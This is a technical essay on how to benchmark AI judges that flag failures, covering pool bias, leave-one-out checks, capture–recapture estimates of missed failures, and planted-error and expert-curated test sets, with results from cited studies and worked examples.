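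But different models do flag different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used several models to run the same system for reviewing scientific papers, then compared the paragraphs flagged by Claude Opus 4.7, by GPT-5.5 and by a group of more efficient models counted as one reviewer. About 32% of the paragraphs flagged by at least one of these three reviewers were flagged by all three. The comparison uses raw flags, so some of the differences may come from false alarms.

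### Judges outside the pool

Pooling changes the scores as well as the coverage. The pool excludes Judge D, which is good at finding subtle failures, in the second and third score columns below and includes it in the last.

| Judge | True sensitivity | Score on pool of A and B | Score on pool of A, B and C | Score on pool of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.5% | 84.5% | 71.2% | 65.6% |
| B | 61% | 79.9% | 67.4% | 62.1% |
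| C | 65% | 66.5% | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| D | 64% | 58.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

Reviewers have checked every flag from each judge in the pool, so the benchmark contains all the failures those judges caught. A pooled judge's score is the number of failures it caught divided by the total number in the benchmark. With A, B and C in the pool, their scores are all too high by the same factor, 1/0.906, so their order is correct. D is outside the pool and gets no credit for the 77 failures that only it would have caught, so it ranks last even though it is more sensitive than B. Adding D to the pool puts all four judges in the correct order.

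Search-engine researchers have studied this problem for decades. They need to know which documents in a large collection are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents per query. TREC, a series of evaluation conferences, was the first to put pooling into practice, according to *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022). In pooling, each participating engine returns a ranked list, people label the top documents from all the lists, and every other document counts as not relevant. Later engines are therefore penalised for retrieving relevant documents that nobody labelled, a problem researchers call pool bias.

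The damage depends on how the organisers built the pool. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) warned that nobody had systematically studied pools built from only one type of engine, such as a pool built from keyword-based engines and used to test neural ones. Voorhees and colleagues then studied this in TREC-8, a collection from 1999 with 86,830 human labels for 50 queries. They ran three neural engines and two keyword baselines, added old entries that had not contributed to the pool, and had people label the 3,842 unlabelled documents near the top of the lists. Only 158 were relevant. Adding them barely changed the ranking of the 134 entries (Kendall's τ above 0.99 between old and new).

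That pool was unusually good, partly because people had helped with some of the searches. Those searches alone contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents, and the new pools, which included neural engines, recovered fewer than 100 of those 1,131. People may add as much to a pool of AI judges. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human reviewers and AI systems mostly flagged different paragraphs, although they may have been looking for different things.

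### Leaving one contributor out

Curators can check for pool bias without any new labels. They remove the items that only one contributor found, score that contributor as if it had never taken part, and see whether its rank changes. In the company's pool of A, B and C, the test gives these results:

| Judge left out | Failures only it found | Its score in the full pool | Its score when left out | Its rank among the three |
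|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 71.2% | 69.3% | Second, then third |
| B | 45 | 67.4% | 65.6% | Third both times |
| C | 142 | 71.8% | 66.5% | First, then third |

C drops from first to last, so the company should expect the pool to be unfair to any new judge that finds failures that A and B miss.

Leaving out one judge at a time can make a pool look fairer than it is, because a closely related judge may have found the same failures. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) addressed this by removing all of a team's entries together. The ranking still changed little, with a τ of 0.98 for a measure of the top 20 results and 0.95 for recall in the top 1,000. The ranking was less stable for recall, which is the closer match to a judge's sensitivity.

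Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, ran the same kind of test on 11 search systems and four datasets. They left out one of six model families at a time and treated as not relevant the documents that only that family had found.

| Dataset | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Largest drop in score (scale of 0 to 1) |
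|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

Their remedy is to label the new items a system finds whenever one joins, which removed all 19 swaps. That result was nearly guaranteed, since the fully labelled pool was the standard of comparison, but the remedy is still the right one. It was also cheap, because GPT-4.1 did the labelling. In a separate comparison of 62 search configurations, Nelson and colleagues reused about 80% of the labels and paid roughly $800 for the remaining 766,350.

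Human review costs much more. If D's false alarms are unrelated to those of B and C, adding D to the company's pool means spending 167 hours reading about 500 more transcripts to confirm 77 failures.

It is better for the company to have people review D's new finds than to have a model label only those items. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of model labelling on 28 search entries in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* They removed the human labels for documents that only one entry had retrieved and had ChatGPT replace them. The more labels ChatGPT supplied for an entry, the further that entry moved from its proper rank, because ChatGPT gave higher ratings than people did. A Llama 3 model did not show this pattern. Both models are old, but the problem would arise with any labeller that is more lenient or stricter than the original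 reviewers. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues advise having the model relabel the whole pool so that every system faces the same bias, but for AI judges that would mean losing the human reference labels.

The leave-one-out test needs some changes for AI judges:

- It needs at least three judges from different families. A benchmark built only from A's flags can't be tested this way, because removing A's unique finds would empty it. With two judges, the one that remains always scores 100%.
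- Curators should leave out a judge's whole family, meaning all versions from one company or with one base model. Judges from different companies can share errors too, so even this may be too lenient.
- If only some of the judges contributed to the pool, they should not appear in the same ranking as the others. On a benchmark built from A's flags, the company should leave A and its relatives out of the ranking altogether. That removes the most inflated scores, but B would still rank above C.
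- If one judge's finds influenced where the curators looked next, deleting those finds is not enough. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) had this problem because it used an adaptive process to choose documents for labelling. The researchers had to rerun the process without each team's entries. Curators who rewrote their rubric after seeing C's finds would likewise have to repeat the search with the old rubric.

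A pool can pass the test and still be incomplete. Voorhees and colleagues point out that such tests rely on existing systems, so they can reveal real problems but can't rule out others. For example, if the company cut off the end of every long transcript, no judge would have unique finds in the missing text, and the test would miss the problem.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture can estimate how many failures no judge found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group has marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the population.

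For two judges, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of confirmed failures that each found, and *m* the number that both found. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Chapman's version works better for small counts and still gives an answer when the two judges have no finds in common:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

A found 645 failures, B found 610, and both found 491.5 on average, so the first formula gives 645 × 610 / 491.5, or about 800, while the true total is 1,000. Chapman's formula gives almost the same estimate as the first because the counts are large.

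| Pair of judges | Both found | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 491.5 | 763.5 | 800 | 37 | 236.5 |
| A and C | 434.5 | 860.5 | 965 | 104 | 139.5 |
| A and D | 360.5 | 924.5 | 1,145 | 221 | 75.5 |

The formula assumes that B is as likely to catch a failure that A missed as one that A flagged. When the same failures are easy for both judges to catch, their overlap is larger than the formula assumes and the estimate is too low. A and D have opposite strengths, so their overlap is smaller than the formula assumes and the estimate is too high.

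This is the same bias as in the flagged-only benchmark. The formula divides B's 610 finds by 76.2%, its score on A's failures, as if that score were B's true sensitivity. Capture–recapture with A and B therefore can't correct B's benchmark score. The company would notice a problem if it added C, because reviewers would then have confirmed 906 failures, more than the 800 estimated from A and B.

The estimate is more accurate if the company makes it separately for each kind of failure. The results from judges A and B then give estimates of 500 obvious, 300 moderate and 200 subtle failures, which match the true totals. They match only because the example assumes that the judges' errors are independent within each kind. The subtle estimate also depends on just four failures that both judges found. If both had found only two of the same subtle failures, Chapman's formula would give an estimate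 of 286, and if they had shared six, it would give 122.

The company also has to base its estimate on confirmed failures, not raw flags. A and B flag 900 and 847 transcripts, with about 582 in common, so using raw flags would give an estimate of 1,309 failures. False alarms inflate this estimate because the judges share a smaller proportion of them than of their correct flags.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, while counting how often files in a huge computer-checked proof use results from other files. They compared a complete list of these uses, taken from the compiled proof, with what a text search found. Two search methods with precisions of 81.8% and 87.4% led to estimates 1.22 and 1.14 times the true number. When one list is complete and correct, as theirs was, the ratio of the estimate to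 the true number always equals one divided by the other list's precision. The simpler search method found 97% of uses within the same file but only 16% of uses across files, so Takamatsu and colleagues recommend separate estimates for each type.

### Tests against known totals

Software engineers started using capture–recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after several people had inspected a document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Each inspector's list of faults counts as one capture. The true number of faults was unknown in the first study, but researchers in a later one put 15 to 29 known faults into each document.

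The estimates were often too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

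More inspectors allow the use of models with weaker assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models by whether they allow faults to differ in how easy they are to find, and whether they allow people to differ in skill. Estimating what AI judges missed requires a model that allows for both. It may also require more than four judges, since Kohli found that nine judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

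Song's data allow a direct check of the Lincoln–Petersen estimate with AI reviewers. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. These counts give an estimate of 102 errors, about a third too low. The counts are rough, but one would expect an underestimate when the same mistakes are easy for both models to find.

Theodoro (2026) ran a more elaborate test in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. An AI agent's actions should all appear in its logs, but logs lose records when equipment fails. Theodoro estimated the total number of actions from the overlap between incomplete logs, then compared the estimate with a complete count kept separately. The logs correspond to judges, and the actions to failures.

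In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the equipment that delivered two of the logs. A third source recorded the system's final state, so it instead missed actions that the agent later overwrote or undid. With all three sources, the 95% confidence interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as misses would lower the share to 90%.

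With only the two logs that failed together, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. Simulations with other kinds of loss showed further ways for the method to fail:

| Problem | Share of intervals containing the true count | Equivalent for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Two logs fail together, with no third source | 4% | Two judges with the same weaknesses |
| Entries matched by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 89% in one setting, 40% in another | Doubt about whether two judges flagged the same failure |
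| No log lists the separate actions in a batch | 76% | Failures in material that no judge receives |
| Logs lose 20% more of the actions that the third source can't see | 19% | Failures that are subtle for every judge |
| Logs lose 12 consecutive actions at a time | 56% | Failures that judges catch or miss in groups, such as all those under one policy |

Nothing in the results showed that these estimates had failed. Wider intervals largely fixed the last problem, but for the others the company would have to know how its judges work and what input they receive. Theodoro also stresses having one source of a different kind. Customer complaints would miss many of the failures that judges also miss, because few customers complain about a refund they should not have received.

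The company could report a range instead of a single estimate by setting an upper limit on the odds ratio. This ratio is the odds that B catches a failure A flagged, divided by the odds that B catches one A missed. Multiplying the estimated number of failures both judges missed by the true odds ratio gives the corrected number. For A and B the true ratio is about 6.4, which raises the estimate from 37 to 236. For A and C it is only 1.3. In Theodoro's experiment, an interval that allowed ratios from 1 to 1.5 contained the true count in 271 of 277 runs. For A and B, however, even a limit of 2 would put the top of the company's range at 838 total failures, which is below the true total.

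Intervals that allow for enough uncertainty may be too wide to help. Theodoro cites a 2026 project that used AI judges and capture–recapture to estimate the number of labelling errors. Its intervals were valid, but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

A random sample of transcripts can serve as the second capture, because its selection does not depend on how easily A detects a failure. If people read a random tenth of the 10,000 transcripts, they find about 100 failures, of which A flagged 64.5 on average, and the formula gives the correct total of 1,000. If the readers miss 10% of the moderate failures and 40% of the subtle ones, whether or not A flagged them, the estimate falls to 890.

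## Planting errors whose location is known

The company can plant failures instead of searching for them. It takes transcripts that people have confirmed are sound, edits a policy violation into a copy of each, and counts how many of the violations a judge flags. No judge chooses which failures enter the benchmark, so none is left out because a judge missed it. But the result depends on which violations people invent.

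### How planting works

1. Designers list the kinds of error they want to test and decide how many of each to plant.
2. They put one error into a copy of each sound output and change as little else as possible.
3. They check that the original really is sound, that the copy contains a real error, and that it still reads naturally.
4. They run the evaluator on both copies separately, without revealing which is which.

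The score, called paired discrimination, is the share of faulty copies the judge flags minus the share of originals it flags. Sensitivity alone can mislead because a judge that flags many faulty copies may also flag many originals. One judge tested for *trajectory-judge* saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome, but that was only 39 points above its flag rate on the originals.

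The choice of which errors to plant can distort a ranking much as a curating judge does. Suppose the company's engineers plant 600 obvious, 300 moderate and 100 subtle violations, because obvious ones are easier to write. If B and C catch planted errors as often as natural ones of the same kind, B scores 68% and C 66%, which reverses their true order. With equal numbers of each kind, C scores 63% and B 50%, which overstates C's lead. But the company knows which mix it planted, so it can report each kind separately.

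In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI research papers to test automated reviewers. When they had a model alter random sentences, it sometimes contradicted a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor detail. They therefore had a model map how each paper's statements supported its main claims, and planted one contradiction at each distance from a main claim in that map. Reviewers caught fewer of the more distant contradictions, so the average score depends on how many distant ones the benchmark contains.

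### Eight kinds of clinical error

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that look up records and place orders in a simulated hospital system. All 193 original runs had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri had scripted 56 of them, mostly where no suitable agent run existed. Ghafouri then created 416 faulty runs, each by making a single edit to an original run. Six open-weight language models judged every run with the full record in view.

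| Planted error | Number | Grader | Checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped lab check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
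| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader never caught a skipped lab check, because it examines only the answer and the orders, and skipping the check changes neither. A benchmark built from the grader's flags would therefore contain none of these 38 faults. The judges were weakest at detecting misreported values, and a majority vote made this worse because most judges missed most of them. In 9 of 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's response mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

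Because all the faults are known, these results can also be used to make a rough estimate of the bias in a flagged-only benchmark. Based on the average rates for each kind of fault, a typical judge would score about 88% on the faults that another judge had flagged, against 84% on all the faults. The real bias is probably larger, because Ghafouri found that the judges' errors largely overlapped. The rule-based checker has different weaknesses from the judges. Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults, which implies that the checker would score about 70% on the faults the majority flagged, very close to its 71% on all the faults.

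The totals in the last row depend on how many faults of each kind Ghafouri planted. If every kind counted equally, the judges' majority verdict would score 88.1%, slightly ahead of the grader's 87.5%. The planted mix also differs from the natural one. Missing lab checks were among the checker's most common complaints in 1,260 unmodified runs, but they make up only 9% of the planted faults. The checker's perfect scores on five kinds of fault are less impressive because the same person designed the faults and the checker.

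### Omissions and real clinical notes

Planting an omission means deleting something, which is harder than it sounds. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes, which write up a doctor's consultation as a clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

The researchers first needed complete notes from which to delete facts. They audited 98 clinician-written notes, and every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, so they repaired the notes before using them. They then tried to remove single facts completely, but 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

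Discarding failed edits also introduces selection, because a fact stated only once is easier to delete cleanly. Fox and colleagues therefore also built notes in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, survived. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its original, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5 rather than the zero it gives in the paired discrimination above. Their best single-score judge reached 0.69 when the fact was completely removed but only 0.53 when a restatement survived. A benchmark containing only clean deletions would have overstated the judge's performance.

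Across eight judge designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. On single notes, the best of these designs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. A benchmark built from its flags would therefore contain very few omissions, the most common kind of error. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but even the best version caught only 36.9% of the omissions.

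Planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. The best design scored 0.939 on the constructed additions and alterations but 0.827 on errors from a physician-curated collection. Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that planted errors are cleaner. But the physicians' collection has no transcripts, so some of the gap may come from the judge having less to check against.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. Fox and colleagues ran three methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission, and an earlier audit had found nothing wrong in the other 174. Each cell gives the share of notes with omissions that the method flagged, followed by its false-alarm rate.

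| Method | Constructed notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8.3%, 6.5% | 29.9%, 9.8% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6%, 2.7% | 51.7%, 22.4% |
| List and check in a single prompt | 36.9%, 6.2% | 85.1%, 44.2% |

A constructed note is missing one fact, whereas a real note is usually missing several. The method with separate steps flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note and 1.1 from each constructed one. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct flags. The earlier audit had used AI models to search for errors, so the 87 known omissions are also flagged items. When the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, the single-prompt method caught 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

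### Text that gives the planted error away

A judge can also score well by recognising signs of the editing instead of the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined three benchmarks for such signs. These benchmarks ask which step or which agent caused a failure, and answering properly should require comparing steps, as when an agent says it is ready to put a book down but an earlier step shows it never found the book.

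In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. The later steps happened to contain no reasoning, so simply choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of the 311 runs. A simple classifier that read each step alone, using only word frequencies, picked the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1 read the whole run and was right 58.8% of the time.

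Xu and Gao propose four tests for problems like this:

- **Input restriction:** Give a simple predictor only part of the input, such as a single step. If it still finds the error, a high score does not prove that a judge compared steps.
- **Cue following:** Move or reword the suspected cue, leave the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answers change. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, ordinary judges lost at most 9 points. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100%, and they lost between 31 and 99 points.
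- **Residual accuracy:** Score the judge only on the items that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- **Aggregation:** Recalculate the results with a different mix of failures or a different metric, and see whether the ranking survives.

On a benchmark with 108 planted and 55 natural failures, a classifier that read one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of the 163. The classifier located 66% of the planted failures and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48% and 55%, so they tied only because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural failures. The type of task may explain some of the difference between planted and natural failures, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from another kind of task.

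On another benchmark, blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a form of F1, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only an exactly correct list of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

The single-step classifier may also have succeeded because some planted errors are so plain that a careful reader could spot them from one step. Xu and Gao could not separate this explanation from the possibility that the classifier detected traces of the editing.

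Scoring the original as well doesn't remove the problem, because only the edited copy carries the traces. The company would also need copies that the same process had edited harmlessly. Ghafouri included 60 of these, such as copies with reordered fields, and the judges' verdicts changed little. That is reassuring for small mechanical edits but is weaker evidence about passages that a language model has rewritten. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted, and rated 8% as obviously AI-written but 34% as not fitting the surrounding sentences.

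A set of planted errors may look unnatural as a whole even if each error looks natural. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the errors in them more plausible than real ones. But about 68% of the model's errors were of two kinds, faulty conditions and mistakes at boundary values, while the students' errors were much more varied.

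*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this coverage. The researchers cut a model's reasoning just before a natural mistake, generated 10,000 artificial mistakes at that point, and found that the natural one was nearly always among them. Exact matches would be rare in long conversations, so the company would have to compare kinds of error instead. It would also need natural failures from a source other than judge A's flags.

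### Failures chosen by human experts

Experts can pick out real failures, so a benchmark needs neither an AI judge to select its items nor artificial text. For *CLExEval*, two physicians and two senior medical interns scored two models' diagnoses of 40 rare cases, with each case presented in five versions containing progressively less information. The 142 "consensus failures" are the outputs they scored 0.25 or lower out of 1 on at least one quality.

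Four AI judges approved between 47.9% and 100% of these failures, even though the judges had been given the right diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge overall, approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the outputs that failed to weigh the alternatives properly. The overall approval rate therefore depends on the mix of failure types the experts chose. The test also can't measure false-alarm rates, because it contained only failures.

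Experts notice errors that AI judges tend to overlook. In *JuICE*, human annotators found a broader range of implicit and culturally specific errors, while AI judges concentrated on explicit language mistakes and factual inaccuracies about a culture. But a set like *CLExEval*'s leaves out routine cases, outputs with middling scores, and failures that the experts missed. Requiring agreement can leave out still more failures.

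Suppose two reviewers read all 10,000 of the company's transcripts. As in the earlier example, each recognises every obvious failure, 90% of the moderate ones and 60% of the subtle ones, and they err independently on failures of the same kind.

| Failures kept | Number | Subtle failures | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that both reviewers reported | 815 | 72 | 68.9% | 66.1% |
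| Those that either reported | 965 | 168 | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 61.0% | 65.0% |

If two careful reviewers read everything but the company kept only the failures they both reported, the benchmark would still rank B above C. It would be better to keep every failure that either reviewer reported, after the two had discussed their disagreements and removed false alarms.

### Checking the sources against one another

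A random sample of unflagged transcripts, correctly weighted, gives the company its real mix of failures but very few examples of each kind. The company can get as many examples as it wants by planting errors. Suppose it reads 910 unflagged transcripts, as before, and also plants 1,000 errors of each kind. It estimates the mix from A's confirmed flags and the sample, and the detection rates from the planted errors. The standard error of C's lead over B then falls from 4 points to about 2.

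Planting errors works only if they are as hard to detect as natural ones. If B caught 40% of the planted subtle errors instead of the 20% it catches of natural ones, its estimated sensitivity would rise to 65%, level with C's. B would catch about 4 of the roughly 18 natural subtle failures in the sample, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 45%, so the sample alone could not show that B catches planted errors more often than natural ones. Failures found by experts or customers would provide more natural cases, though they would have their own selection bias.

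Planted errors can also test the human reviewers. The company could mix some into the transcripts the reviewers read and count how many they miss. If the reviewers caught 90% of the planted moderate errors and 60% of the subtle ones, the company could divide the number of natural failures they found in each category by that category's rate. In the earlier example, where reviewers caught failures at these rates, this would bring the estimates for B and C back to 61% and 65%, again assuming that planted and natural errors are equally hard to spot.

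The random sample can also help check whether the designers' list of errors is complete. If any of the roughly 36 failures in it fits none of the planted kinds, the list needs another entry. If all of them fit, up to about 8% of the failures that A missed could still be of kinds missing from the list.
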